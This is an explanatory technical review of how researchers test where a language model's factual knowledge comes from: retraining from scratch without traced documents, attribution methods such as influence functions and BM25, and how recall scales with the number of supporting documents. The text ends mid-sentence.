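# Pretraining from scratch without traced documents to test whether knowledge survives

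## What does retraining without the traced documents test?

A language model is a program that predicts text. Developers pretrain it on a very large body of text, the pretraining corpus, adjusting it until it predicts that text well. The corpus consists of documents, such as web pages, news articles and encyclopedia entries. Software splits each document into tokens, which are words or fragments of words stored as whole numbers. The model uses its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it, to assign a probability to every possible next token. The loss measures how wrong the prediction was, and it is higher when the model gave a lower probability to the token that actually came next. Each training step computes the loss on a batch of text and shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that reduces it. Training repeats this step thousands of times.

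Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.6-billion-parameter model on 33.6 billion tokens in *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained 6.9-billion-parameter models on 550 billion tokens in *Deep Ignorance*.

A language model learns to answer factual questions from its training documents, without anyone entering the facts one at a time. Researchers often write a fact as a triple of subject, relation and object. *Rewriting History* (Nadkarni, Elazar and colleagues, 2025) gives the example ("France", "capital city", "Paris"), and counts the fact as learned if the model picks "Paris" from a list of candidates to complete "The capital city of France is". A supporting document is any training document that states the fact or helps a model learn it. The capital of France has a great many supporting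 documents, while the birthplace of a minor painter may have only three.

Suppose a researcher has traced a model's knowledge of that birthplace to a list of documents. The list is a guess about which documents caused the model to know the fact. To test it, the researcher removes those documents (the withheld set) from the corpus, trains a new model on the remainder from random starting parameters, and asks it the same question. The new model is the counterfactual model, and the model trained on the full corpus is the baseline model. Whatever the counterfactual model still knows about the fact, above guessing, is residual knowledge. Training has to start from scratch because a model that has already learned from a document retains the effects in its parameters.

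### The quantity

The effect of the withheld set S on a fact f is a difference between two averages:

Δ(f, S) = E[ m_f( A(D) ) ] − E[ m_f( A(D ∖ S) ) ]

D is the full pretraining corpus, and D ∖ S is the corpus with S removed. A is the training procedure, which includes the model's size and design, the number of training steps and everything else that turns a corpus into a finished model. The score m_f measures how well a model does on the fact. For example, it can be 1 if the model ranks the right answer first and 0 otherwise, or it can be the probability the model assigns to the right answer. E is the average over training randomness. Two runs on the same corpus produce different models because they start from different random parameters and process the documents in a different order. The seed is the number that fixes these random choices.

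Suppose ten baseline models choose the right answer out of four 90% of the time on average, and ten counterfactual models do so 40% of the time. Δ, the contribution of the withheld documents, is then 50 percentage points. Residual knowledge is the counterfactual models' 40% minus the 25% expected from guessing, or 15 points. A fact can have both a large Δ and a good deal of residual knowledge. Δ can also be negative if the withheld documents were misleading the model.

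The definition averages over training runs because a single model's behavior depends on its random seed. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues, 2025) treats each run as one draw from a probability distribution over models, and the corpus as shaping that distribution. In a small regression problem, removing one data point barely moved the mean prediction but made the retrained models disagree much more with one another, a change that the average does not show.

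### Attribution scores and unlearning

Training-data attribution estimates how much each training document contributed to a model's output, usually without any retraining. A well-known method, the influence function, uses the slope and curvature of the loss around the finished model to compute how the parameters would shift if one document counted very slightly less in the training loss, then extrapolates to complete removal. The resulting score is a prediction of Δ. The derivation assumes that the loss has a single lowest point and that training finds it, which Mlodozeniec and colleagues call unrealistic for deep learning. *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning* (2026) reviews earlier findings that practical influence calculations can track a meaningful quantity that differs from the one actual retraining measures.

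Researchers therefore grade attribution methods by retraining. *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution* (Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse, 2026) describes the standard test, the linear datamodeling score. Researchers draw random subsets of the training data and use the attribution method to predict the output of a model trained on each one. They then train several models on each subset and compute the rank correlation between the predictions and the models' average outputs. Rank correlation depends on the order of the outputs, not the size of the differences between them, so a method can score well and still misjudge how much a model's knowledge of one fact would decline if the documents traced to that fact were removed.

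Researchers use forecasts because retraining takes so much compute. To measure the effect of removing 50 text sequences, one at a time, from a set of 1,024, *LoRIF* (2026) trained a small model 2,550 times. For each of 50 seeds, it did one run on the full data and 50 runs with one sequence missing.

Unlearning changes the parameters of the finished baseline model so that the model behaves as though it had never been trained on S. Here too the retrained model defines success. *Causal Routing for Unlearning* (2026) describes retraining on the remaining data as achieving the goal by definition, and approximate unlearning as an attempt to match its result with less compute. Liu and colleagues call retraining the "golden baseline". The retrained model is the standard because S never influenced its parameters. An unlearned model that fails a question might have lost the knowledge or might only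 have stopped producing it.

Some unlearning methods provably cannot match retraining. *On the Impossibility of Retrain Equivalence in Machine Unlearning* (2025) proves this in a simple linear model for gradient ascent, which raises the model's loss on the documents to forget. Two copies of the model learn from the same two batches of data in opposite orders. When gradient ascent is then applied to both, they move apart exponentially fast, so at some point at least one is outside any fixed tolerance around the retrained model. A researcher who wants to know what S contributed therefore cannot count on such a method to replace retraining.

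### Counterfactual memorization

The leave-out formula has a forerunner in work on image classifiers. Feldman and Zhang (2020), in *What Neural Networks Memorize and Why*, defined the memorization of a training example as the probability that a model labels it correctly after training with it, minus the same probability after training without it. Estimating this directly is impractical at any useful scale. They calculated that 50,000 examples would require millions of training runs for a standard error below 0.1. Instead, they trained each model on a random subset of the data. Each run then serves as a "with" run for the examples in its subset and a "without" run for all the others, so the same set of models can be used to estimate memorization for every example. They trained 2,000 models for ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs.

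Zhang, Ippolito and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models*, carried the idea over to text. For a document x they define

mem(x) = average of M(x) over models trained with x − average of M(x) over models trained without x

where M(x) is the share of the document's tokens that a model predicts correctly from the words before them. They took about 2.1 million documents from each of three corpora: news articles, general web pages and Wikipedia. For each corpus they trained 400 models of about 112 million parameters, each on a random quarter of the documents. Any given document was thus present for roughly 100 models and absent for roughly 300.

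Unusual text scored highest, such as passages in capital letters, tables and pages in several languages, followed by reports of particular events. One news story about a suspended Texas student scored 0.28, so models trained on it correctly predicted 28 percentage points more of its tokens than models trained without it. Automatically generated notices about stock options scored only about 0.036, because a model could predict one from the many similar notices in the corpus. Among the roughly 38,000 news documents with at least one near-duplicate, scores tended to fall as the number of duplicates rose (a correlation of −0.39).

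The same 400 models also show how one training document affects predictions on a different text. Predictions on most held-out articles barely depended on any single training document. The largest effects, up to 0.38, came from training documents almost identical to the held-out article. The effect was 0.07 when the training document and the held-out article were two outlets' reports of the same hockey game.

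Zhang and colleagues rejected the obvious design of comparing two models that differ in a single document, because the randomness of training hides so small an effect. According to *TRAP* (2026), one pair of models trained on complementary random halves of a corpus gives an unbiased but noisy estimate. *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles* (2024) calls memorization averaged over training runs "architectural" because the average characterizes a training procedure and not any one finished model, which is also true of Δ.

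Unlike the test of a traced fact, counterfactual memorization removes one document and scores the model on that document's own words. Its designers meant it to filter out common knowledge, so every page that names Paris as the capital of France could score near zero while every model knows the fact. Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025), in *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, measured how misleading a low score can be. They trained 1,000 copies of a 1.3-billion-parameter model further, each on a random half of 1,500 question-and-answer records, some of which had near-copies in the set. Records with near-copies had about a third as much influence on their own predictions as unique records did, yet the models reproduced their answers about five times more closely, by a standard measure of text overlap. A test of where a fact came from therefore has to withhold all the documents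 that support it. Removing a group also has a more stable effect than removing a single example, as *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products* (2025) points out.

### What a result can mean

The counterfactual model may do worse on the fact because it lacks the evidence or because it is weaker overall. Withholding documents also removes text that builds general language ability, and a large enough withheld set would lower the score on almost anything. Training both models on the same amount of text helps address this problem. O'Brien and colleagues did so by running their filtered models slightly more than once through the smaller corpus, to reach the same 550 billion tokens as the baseline. Scoring the models on facts whose documents stayed in can also help show whether the counterfactual model is weaker overall.

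Nadkarni and colleagues did the second with OLMo 2, a model whose developers have published its training data and saved intermediate states. They retrained it over one stretch of pretraining, not from scratch, and replaced the documents in that stretch that mentioned both the subject and the object of facts the model had just learned. Accuracy on those facts fell while accuracy on all other facts hardly changed, which suggests that the lost evidence caused the drop. But accuracy stayed 31 to 67 percentage points above that of a rule that always names the most common answer for the relation. The learning disappeared only when they replaced every document that mentioned either the subject or the object, which made up between 17% and 44% of the documents. The partial drop shows that the documents mentioning both were a cause of the learning but not the only one.

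If the score does not fall, the traced documents may still have contributed to the knowledge. There are several other possible explanations, and the most ordinary is that the search missed some relevant documents. *DETER* (2026) reports that a filter for medical text, set to the threshold that best balances misses against false alarms, would leave 15% of the medical documents in the corpus. Liu and colleagues had a similar problem with exact wording. They collected 50-token passages that a model could complete word for word, deleted every exact copy from the corpus and trained again from scratch. The new model still completed up to 40% of the passages, and for every one of these they checked, they found a near-duplicate that the filter had missed. Deleting any text that shared five consecutive tokens with a passage cut the share completed to about 1%. But it also removed about 31% of the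 corpus, which brings back the earlier problem that a model trained on much less text is weaker.

A model can also infer a fact from text that never states it. In *General progress substitutes for specific training data in language models* (2026), Marosi and Antal trained chess models on games in which no king ever came under attack. At the first attack on a king in a new game, these models gave the top rank among legal replies to the move actually played in 65–68% of cases, against 68–71% for models that had trained on such positions. Marosi and Antal found a comparable effect for the capitals of countries in web-text models of 7 billion parameters, though in that experiment they left the text in place and switched off part of the training signal. Pages about ministries, embassies and state visits could plausibly teach a model a good deal about Paris even without the sentence that names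 it as the capital. Whether such pages count as missed supporting documents or as material for inference is partly a matter of definition, but it determines how large the withheld set has to be.

Some questions are also easy to answer without the knowledge being tested. Guessing on a four-way multiple-choice test gives 25% on average, and a model that has never read what a country's capital is may still get it right by naming the country's most famous city. On such questions, Δ could be small even if the search found every supporting document, because the counterfactual model can still score well by guessing.

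Finally, the experiment may have been too small. With one model on each side, it has low statistical power, the probability of detecting an effect of a given size. Nadkarni and colleagues got different results even when they repeated the same stretch of training from the same starting point, with the same data in the same order. The withheld documents could therefore have mattered a good deal even if the score on a single fact is unchanged between a single pair of models.

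## How does recall depend on the number of supporting documents?

Withholding documents can lower a model's score on a fact only if the baseline model knew the fact. Language models recall a fact much more reliably when many documents support it, and they miss most facts that appear in only a handful. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (Kandpal, Deng and colleagues, 2023) measured this relationship in very large corpora and then tested it by retraining. Long-tail knowledge is the many facts that each appear rarely.

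### Counting the documents

Nobody can read hundreds of gigabytes of text to find every document that supports a fact, so Kandpal and colleagues instead counted a document as relevant to a question if it mentioned both the question's main subject and the answer. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted every document that mentions both Dante and Florence. They found these documents by entity linking, in which software matches each name in a text to a database entry, so that "Dante" and "Alighieri" count as the same person. Processing 2.1 terabytes of text from five corpora took about three weeks on a machine with 128 processor cores.

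The questions came from TriviaQA and Natural Questions, two standard collections of factual questions with known answers. If a question named several things, Kandpal and colleagues chose the one that appeared most often in the same documents as the answer. They dropped questions with no relevant documents, because the software had probably made a mistake. Their curve has no point at zero documents, which is the condition a retraining experiment tries to create.

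To check the method, they read one randomly chosen relevant document for each of 300 TriviaQA questions. Of these documents, 33% contained enough information to answer the question, 27% contained something useful but not enough, and 40% were no help. A question with 300 relevant documents by this count may thus have only about 100 that state the answer. Simpler counts, of documents that mentioned the subject alone or the answer alone, worked less well. Accuracy also rose with these counts, but that relationship disappeared among questions whose subject and answer appeared together in fewer than five documents.

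### The frequency curve

Kandpal and colleagues gave each model four example questions with answers, followed by the test question, and marked a reply correct only if it matched an accepted answer exactly. The largest model in the BLOOM family, with 176 billion parameters, got 25% of TriviaQA questions right when its corpus held about 10 relevant documents and more than 55% when it held about 10,000, a gain of roughly 10 percentage points for each tenfold increase in documents. The GPT-Neo family, which was trained on a different corpus, followed the same pattern. Document counts from the five corpora had rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.97, so facts that are rare in one corpus also tend to be rare in others.

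Models do worse on questions with few relevant documents, but not because those questions are harder to understand. For some of the Natural Questions, five annotators had each given an answer with the necessary background text in front of them, so Kandpal and colleagues could score one annotator against the other four. People did best on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, the reverse of the models' pattern. GPT-Neo models also did better on these questions than on ones with many relevant documents when the prompt included the Wikipedia passage with the answer. The human comparison does not show that rare facts are as easy to memorize as common ones, because the annotators were reading and not remembering.

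More recent studies find the same relationship with other ways of counting. *NanoKnow* (2026) used a language model to verify that each counted document contained the answer, which should remove many of the irrelevant matches in Kandpal and colleagues' counts. Accuracy was still more than twice as high on questions with frequent answers as on questions with rare ones. *Tracing Multilingual Factual Knowledge Acquisition in Pretraining* (2025) reports that the probability of correct recall rises almost linearly with the logarithm of a fact's frequency, across several languages and six saved states of OLMo, an openly documented model.

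### Model size

Larger models recall more at every frequency. On TriviaQA questions with more than 100,000 relevant documents, the 176-billion-parameter BLOOM was over four times as accurate as the 560-million-parameter version. On Natural Questions with fewer than 100 relevant documents, accuracy rose almost exactly in proportion to the logarithm of the parameter count. Kandpal and colleagues extended that trend to estimate how large a model would need to be to match people on rare facts. They give the size as a quadrillion parameters in one part of their paper and more than a quintillion in another. Even the smaller figure is more than 5,000 times the size of the largest BLOOM model, so neither deserves much weight as a forecast.

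Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026), in *Predictable Confabulations*, studied much newer models. They asked 38 models to list ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, and used software to check the references against bibliographic databases. They then fitted a formula to the scores:

quality = σ(α log P + β log S + γ)

P is the number of parameters. S is the number of scholarly works on the topic, which Smith and colleagues used as a stand-in for the training data because they could not inspect it. The function σ turns any number into a score between 0 and 1, and the logarithms are to base 10. For 16 models with 1 to 405 billion parameters, they estimated α at 1.48 and β at 0.46, and the formula accounted for 60% of the variation in the scores. With these values, multiplying P by ten raises the score as much as multiplying S by about 1,600. This ratio does not measure how many more times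 a model would need to see a given fact, because new works on a topic mostly add new facts rather than repeat old ones.

The typical paper that an 8-billion-parameter Llama model recalled correctly had 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version, so the larger model could recall less-cited papers. But even DeepSeek V4 Pro, with 1.6 trillion parameters, scored 0.90 on climate change and 0.43 on preventing school dropout in rural areas, a topic with only 32 works. These results are correlational, because newer and larger models also tend to have better training data. Smith and colleagues say that establishing cause would require controlled pretraining experiments.

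### The retraining test

Kandpal and colleagues ran such an experiment, though on a much smaller model. They trained a baseline model with 4.8 billion parameters on C4, a 305-gigabyte corpus of English web pages. They sorted TriviaQA questions into bins by number of relevant documents (1 to 10, 10 to 100, and so on) and drew 100 questions from each bin, several hundred in total. They then deleted all the documents relevant to any sampled question, about 30% of the corpus, and trained a counterfactual model from scratch on the rest.

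The counterfactual model did significantly worse than the baseline on questions that originally had many relevant documents. On questions that had few, the two models scored about the same because both did badly. This small gap doesn't show that the documents for rare facts were unimportant, since a baseline that gets 5% of a bin right can lose at most 5 points. Sampling error in a bin of 100 questions could also hide a difference that small.

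The counterfactual model also had less training. Each model made one pass through its corpus, so the counterfactual model took 30% fewer steps, and Kandpal and colleagues acknowledge that this made it slightly worse overall. To address this, they scored the two models only on the questions whose documents they had deleted, but a shorter training run lowers scores on those questions too. A comparison with questions whose documents remained in the corpus would have helped to separate the effect of deleting documents from the effect of training for fewer steps.

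Shorter training probably explains little of the drop, because Kandpal and colleagues estimate that even a corpus five times as large usually improves accuracy only a little. But every page in the 30% they removed mentioned at least one linked pair of subject and answer, so the remaining pages were probably poorer in factual text of every kind than if they had removed pages at random. The experiment supports the claim that relevant documents cause recall, but its estimate of how much recall they cause is less reliable.

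### Experiments with invented facts

Common and rare facts differ in more than frequency. A famous city appears in more kinds of text than an obscure painter does, and more of the surrounding text hints at the facts about it. Researchers can separate the effect of frequency from these differences by inventing facts that no existing document supports and inserting them into the training text as often as they choose.

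Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in *Physics of Language Models*, trained models from scratch on biographies of 100,000 invented people, each with six attributes such as a birthday, a university and an employer. In the basic version, each person had one biography, with the six sentences always in the same order. They then trained the model further on questions and answers about half of the people, to teach it the format, and tested it on questions about the other half. The model had memorized the biographies almost perfectly but answered only 9.7% of the test questions correctly.

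With five biographies per person, each worded differently and with its sentences in a different order, accuracy rose to 96.6%. Five different wordings with the sentences in a fixed order gave 41%, and the same six sentences in five different orders gave 70%. Repetition alone did not help, as a model with 682 million parameters still failed after 1,350 passes through data with one biography per person.

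Allen-Zhu and Li traced the failure to how the model had stored the facts. They trained simple classifiers to predict a person's attributes from the model's internal state at different points in a biography. When the model had trained on one biography per person, the classifiers could not identify the employer until the word just before the employer's name. The model had in effect learned which employer comes after a particular birthday and university. When it had trained on varied biographies, the classifiers could identify nearly every attribute as soon as the model had processed the person's name, which is all that a question supplies. Including varied biographies of some people also improved the model's answers about people with only one.

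That last result may explain why variety matters less in ordinary pretraining, where a model has already learned from varied text about many other subjects. Chang, Park and colleagues (2024), in *How Do Large Language Models Acquire Factual Knowledge During Pretraining?*, resumed the pretraining of OLMo models with 1 and 7 billion parameters from saved states and added 120 passages about things that do not exist, such as a government of Mars. They inserted 40 passages ten times each, word for word and 100 training steps apart. They inserted another 40 ten times each with new wording every time, and the remaining 40 only once. Throughout training, they measured the probability that the model assigned to the right ending of sentences about each passage.

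The probability jumped within a few steps of each exposure and then sank until the next one. A model in ordinary pretraining thus learns a fact by accumulating small gains faster than it loses them. Exact copies produced larger jumps than reworded passages, but their effect faded faster. About a thousand steps after the last exposure, the gains from both were about equal.

Wei, Godbole and colleagues also compared exact copies with rewordings in *Hubble* (2025), a set of models they pretrained from scratch with test passages inserted at random places in the corpus. Prompted with only an invented person's name, an 8-billion-parameter model supplied more of that person's details after training on many reworded biographies than after training on as many exact copies. *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) reports a similar advantage for varied examples on questions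 that require a model to apply a fact or combine it with others.

### Forgetting and learning thresholds

Forgetting implies that a fact can be too rare for a model ever to learn. In Chang and colleagues' experiment, the share of a gain that remained fell linearly with the logarithm of training time. They extended the lines to estimate when nothing would remain, and called that interval the learnability threshold. If a fact appears at longer intervals than this, each gain disappears before the next one.

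For the 7-billion-parameter model, the threshold fell between about 70 billion and 1.1 trillion tokens, depending on the stage of training and the type of test. With a threshold of 100 billion tokens, a fact would have to appear five or six times, evenly spaced, in a training run of 550 billion tokens such as O'Brien and colleagues'. These thresholds are rough, because Chang and colleagues followed the model for only about 6 billion tokens after the last exposure. They also depend on the training recipe, and dropped to between about 2 and 9 billion tokens when batches were one-sixteenth the size.

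Wei and colleagues found forgetting in full pretraining runs, in which they trained 1-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens and inserted the test passages during only part of each run. A model that trained on the passages only in the first quarter had not memorized them by the end of the run, while one that trained on them only in the last quarter had memorized more than a model that trained on them throughout. A fact's score can therefore depend on when its documents appear as well as on how many there are. *From Data to Knowledge* (2025) proposes plotting recall against the number of encounters, partly because a model may not learn a fact at any single moment.

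A model also has to develop a way of looking up facts before it can store many of them. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained small models, most with 44 million parameters, on invented biographies and tested them on wordings not in the training text. The models quickly learned general patterns, such as which birthplaces are common. Their performance then stopped improving for a long time before they began to learn about individuals.

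The length of this plateau grew almost in proportion to the number of people in the data, and it was shorter when some people appeared much more often than others. During the plateau, the models were developing the internal links that connect a name to its attributes. When Zucchet and colleagues restarted training with these links taken from a model that had passed the plateau, the new model had no plateau. They conclude that a model does not retain what it trains on before the plateau ends. As with Allen-Zhu and Li's varied biographies, how well a model learns about one person depends partly on the text about other people.

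These experiments also show that larger models need fewer exposures. In Chang and colleagues' test, each exposure raised the probability of the right answer more in the 7-billion-parameter model than in the 1-billion-parameter one. Wei and colleagues inserted passages 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times, and their 8-billion-parameter models showed measurable memorization at lower counts than their 1-billion-parameter models. *FictionalQA* (2025) describes this pattern as consistent across earlier memorization research.

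Recall also depends on the size of the corpus. When Wei and colleagues spread the same number of copies through 500 billion tokens instead of 100 billion, the models memorized less on nearly every task. The number of supporting documents is therefore of little use for predicting recall without the size of the model and the length of its training run.

### What the curve implies for withholding documents

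Because recall rises with the logarithm of the document count, removing most of a common fact's documents may barely change the score. BLOOM's accuracy changed by about 10 points for each tenfold change in relevant documents. At that rate, if 10,000 documents support a fact, withholding half of them would lower accuracy by about 3 points, withholding 90% by about 10, and withholding 99% by about 20. If the search for these documents missed 15% of them, removing the rest would lower accuracy by only about 8 points. To show that a model learned a common fact from its supporting documents, researchers have to remove nearly all of them.

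This arithmetic assumes that a fact with 100 of its 10,000 documents remaining behaves like a fact that only ever had 100. The model would probably recall the first fact better, because the corpus would still contain other text about the same subjects, which also supported learning in Nadkarni and colleagues' experiment.

For rare facts, the withheld set is small, but the baseline model answers few questions about them correctly. Even the largest BLOOM model correctly answered only about a quarter of the questions with 10 relevant documents, so removing all of those documents could lower its score on these questions by at most about 25 points.

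Researchers can leave more room for accuracy to drop by testing only facts that the baseline model demonstrably knows, as Nadkarni and colleagues did. A score of 25% on rare questions averages over some facts the model knows and many it does not. But selecting questions the model answers correctly also favors those it can guess, and withholding documents would not change those answers.

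## How are the documents to withhold found?

Researchers rarely have a list of the documents that support a fact, so they search the corpus for them. Some look for documents that name both the subject and the object of the fact. Others rank documents by shared words, similarity of meaning, or estimated effect on the model. To remove a whole topic, researchers delete every document that a word list or trained classifier marks.

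Two numbers describe the quality of a withheld set. Recall is the share of the corpus's supporting documents that the set contains. Precision is the share of the set's documents that are supporting documents. (Recall here describes a search, not a model's memory.) Low precision means that useful text is withheld unnecessarily, which weakens the counterfactual model. Low recall leaves supporting documents in the corpus, so the new model can still learn the fact.

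### Why recall matters most

Suppose that 10,000 documents support a fact and a search finds 95% of them. Withholding those leaves 500. Reading the BLOOM curve as a straight line on a logarithmic scale, from 25% accuracy at 10 documents to about 55% at 10,000, gives

accuracy ≈ 25 + 10 × (log₁₀ n − 1)

where n is the number of documents and accuracy is in percent. For n = 500, the result is about 42%. A search with 95% recall would therefore lower accuracy only from about 55% to 42%, and a researcher could easily take the remaining 42% as proof that the model had learned the fact from something else.

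This calculation is only illustrative, because nobody has run the experiment and the curve compares different questions with each other.

On this curve, the drop in accuracy depends only on the share of documents the search missed. To bring accuracy down to 25%, the search would have to find 9,990 of the 10,000 documents.

Researchers also have trouble measuring recall. They can estimate precision by reading a sample of the withheld documents, as Kandpal and colleagues did, but to estimate recall they need to know what the search missed. C4, the web corpus in that experiment, contains about 365 million passages. If 500 supporting passages remained in it, a random sample of 10,000 passages would have about a 1.4% chance of including any of them.

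### Entity co-occurrence

For their co-occurrence search, Kandpal and colleagues ran their entity-linking software over the corpus once and stored, for each person, place or thing, the ID numbers of all the documents that mention it. They could then find the documents for each new question by looking up these lists. For Dante's birthplace, for example, they kept the ID numbers that appeared on the lists for both Dante and Florence.

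The method relies on an earlier finding that a text naming both the subject and the object of a fact often states the fact. The precision is modest, since only a third of the documents that Kandpal and colleagues read contained the full answer. The search also misses documents when the software fails to recognise a name. For example, a page that gives Dante's birthplace but calls him only "the poet who wrote the *Inferno*" could be missing from the list for Dante.

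Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, used a wider search. They trained small models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens, with and without the sentences that support certain facts. To find those sentences, they matched alternative names and related words, such as "French" for France. They also removed sentences that named only one of a fact's two entities if the corpus mentioned that entity fewer than 30,000 times. They kept sentences that named only a more common entity, such as France, because deleting them would have removed a large share of the corpus.

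Even with this wider search, accuracy on facts the corpus supported fell by only 3 to 4 percentage points. The deletions also made some other questions easier. For example, Warsaw was largely gone from the corpus, so it no longer competed with Prague as the answer to a multiple-choice question about the Czech capital.

Co-occurrence remains popular partly because it takes little compute. Nadkarni and colleagues note that in a corpus of billions of documents, only the simplest methods, such as searching for terms, are practical.

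### Lexical retrieval

Lexical retrieval ranks documents by the words they share with a query. The usual method is BM25, which Robertson and Zaragoza (2009), in *The Probabilistic Relevance Framework*, trace to work on document search in the 1970s and 1980s. The query can be a question, or a question together with its answer. In a standard form, which follows Stanford NLP's *Okapi BM25*, the score of document d for query q is

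score(d, q) = Σ log(N / df) × (k₁ + 1) × tf / (k₁ × (1 − b + b × L / L_avg) + tf)

The sum runs over the words in the query. N is the number of documents in the corpus, df is the number that contain the word, and tf is how often the word appears in document d. L is the length of d, and L_avg is the average document length. The constants k₁ and b control how much repetition and length matter. Without tuning, k₁ is usually set between 1.2 and 2, and b to 0.75.

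The logarithm gives rare words more weight. In a corpus of a million documents, a word that appears in 1,000 of them, such as "Dante", might have a weight of 6.9 (with natural logarithms), while a word that appears in 100,000, such as "born", would have a weight of 2.3. The rest of the formula limits the value of repetition. With k₁ = 1.2 and a document of average length, one mention counts for the word's full weight, three mentions for 1.57 times that weight and ten for 1.96 times. The total stays below 2.2 times the weight, however often the word appears.

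BM25 compares words without regard to meaning. A page that states the fact in other words or another language scores low. A guide to Florence that quotes Dante and mentions where its own author was born could score high without stating the fact.

BM25 also ranks documents without setting a cutoff, so researchers have to decide how many to withhold. If 10,000 documents support a fact and researchers withhold the top 1,000, recall cannot exceed 10%.

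### Dense retrieval

Dense retrieval is designed to match texts by meaning instead of words. A neural network called an encoder turns every passage into a vector, a fixed-length list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The same encoder, or a companion to it, turns the query into a vector, and the search ranks passages by how closely their vectors match the query's. It can therefore find a passage that shares no words with the query.

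Similarity search can return passages that don't state the same fact. A passage about another Italian poet's birthplace may be very close to a question about Dante's. The result also depends heavily on where the vectors come from. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested a search that used the model's own final-layer representation of the last token as the vector, and it did poorly in every setting of a controlled benchmark.

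Some developers use dense retrieval as a substitute for measuring influence. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) finds training passages by the similarity of their representations to a model's output, because calculating influence is intractable at that scale. The paper describes the method as a proxy, not a causal account, so a researcher would still have to withhold the passages and retrain the model to learn whether they affected the output.

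### Gradient-based attribution

Searches by name, word or meaning can run without the trained model. Gradient-based attribution uses the model to estimate which documents affected its answer. The gradient of a text is a list with one number per parameter, which shows how the loss on that text would change if the parameter increased slightly. The influence function scores a training document z for a question q as

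I(z, q) = ∇L(q)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

where ∇L(q) and ∇L(z) are the gradients of the loss on the question, with its answer, and on the document. Without the middle term, the score is large when a training step on the document would also lower the loss on the question. H is the Hessian, a table that describes how the loss curves in every direction. Its inverse allows for the fact that parameters move further in flat directions than in steep ones.

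The formula's assumptions about the loss rarely hold for neural networks, and Sindlinger and colleagues point out that the standard mathematical fixes change what the formula estimates, so it no longer predicts the effect of removing the document.

The size of the calculation is another obstacle. For a model with 8 billion parameters, H has 64 billion billion entries. At four bytes per number, storing the full gradients of 365 million passages would take about 12 exabytes. TrackStar, a method from Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining*, makes the calculation possible with several shortcuts:

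1. It computes gradients only for the finished model and divides each number by its typical size, which the training software has already estimated.
2. It multiplies each gradient by fixed random matrices, which compress it to 65,536 numbers while roughly preserving the products between gradients.
3. It replaces the Hessian with a much smaller matrix, built from the compressed gradients of training passages and test questions. Including the test questions reduces the weight of features that they all share, such as the wording "is located in the following country".
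4. It scales every compressed gradient to the same length, so that long or unusual passages do not dominate the ranking.

A passage's influence score for a question is the dot product of their compressed gradients. Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues stored the compressed gradients of all 365 million passages in C4, which took up 87 terabytes, and could then score any new question against them.

### The tail-patch test

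Retraining an 8-billion-parameter model for every question would have taken too much compute, so Chang, Rajagopal and colleagues measured influence with a method they call tail-patching. They trained the finished model for one more step on a single retrieved passage, using the original training settings, and recorded how much the probability of the right answer changed. They averaged this change over the top ten passages for each question and over all questions.

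They ran the test on 5,415 questions about facts such as the country where a college is located. They also used another language model to judge whether each retrieved passage stated the fact. They checked its judgments by hand and found that it was wrong about 13% of the passages it accepted and 11% of those it rejected. The results for all of C4 follow, with the rise in probability in percentage points.

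| Search method | Questions with a passage stating the fact in the top ten | Average rise in probability |
|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | 0.83 |
| Gecko, a dense retriever | 82.6% | 0.54 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | 2.11 |
| TrackStar without the Hessian substitute | 39.3% | 1.95 |
| TrackStar without that or equal-length gradients | 1.5% | 0.04 |

BM25 was much better at finding passages that state a fact, but a training step on TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer about two and a half times as much as a step on BM25's. The same pattern appeared in a smaller test on 19.6 million Wikipedia sentences, where existing annotations identified the sentences that state each fact. One step on those sentences raised the probability by 0.52 points on average, compared with 0.90 for the sentences TrackStar retrieved. So the documents that state a fact are often not the ones that raise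 its probability most.

Many of TrackStar's passages supported a guess instead. When the question was a Dutch poet's native language, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam. When the question was which city Alemayehu Shumye died in, the top passage was about a professor with the same first name. The retrieved passages contained at least part of the answer's name 62% of the time, and such passages may simply make the model more likely to produce that name.

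The tail-patch test measures the effect of adding one document to a trained model, not of withholding documents from training. If the model already knows a common fact well, another document that states it will have little effect, even if thousands of such documents taught it the fact. The test also favours gradient methods, since the product of two gradients approximates the effect of a single training step. TrackStar's lead is therefore weak evidence that withholding its passages would remove more knowledge than withholding BM25's.

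As the model grew and trained for longer, TrackStar's rankings included more passages that state the fact, so the gap between the methods may be smaller for larger models.

### Attribution research in 2025 and 2026

More recent work has explained some weaknesses of gradient methods and improved the methods. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) compared attribution methods on selecting training data, filtering toxic text and tracing facts. No method was best at everything, and simple methods that use no attribution sometimes did just as well. They also argue that earlier fact-tracing tests favoured word matching because the supporting documents shared so many words with the questions.

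Yu and colleagues tested this kind of explanation by changing one property of the data at a time. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model further on invented facts, so they knew exactly which documents had taught it each fact. For a fact with N documents, they measured recall as the share of those documents ranked in the top N. As the number of documents per fact rose from 1 to 50, recall fell from about 0.9 to below 0.1 for TRAK and from 0.70 to 0.45 for EK-FAC, both established gradient methods. This is a serious problem for withholding experiments, because a common fact has far more than 50 supporting documents. BM25 performed well throughout, though Yu and colleagues note that their invented names made word matching easy.

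They traced the failures to the way gradient methods score a document. Only a few tokens carry the evidence for a fact, and averaging over the whole document buries them. The usual training loss makes the problem worse, because the gradient for a token shrinks toward zero as the model becomes confident in it. If p is the probability that the model gives the correct token, then

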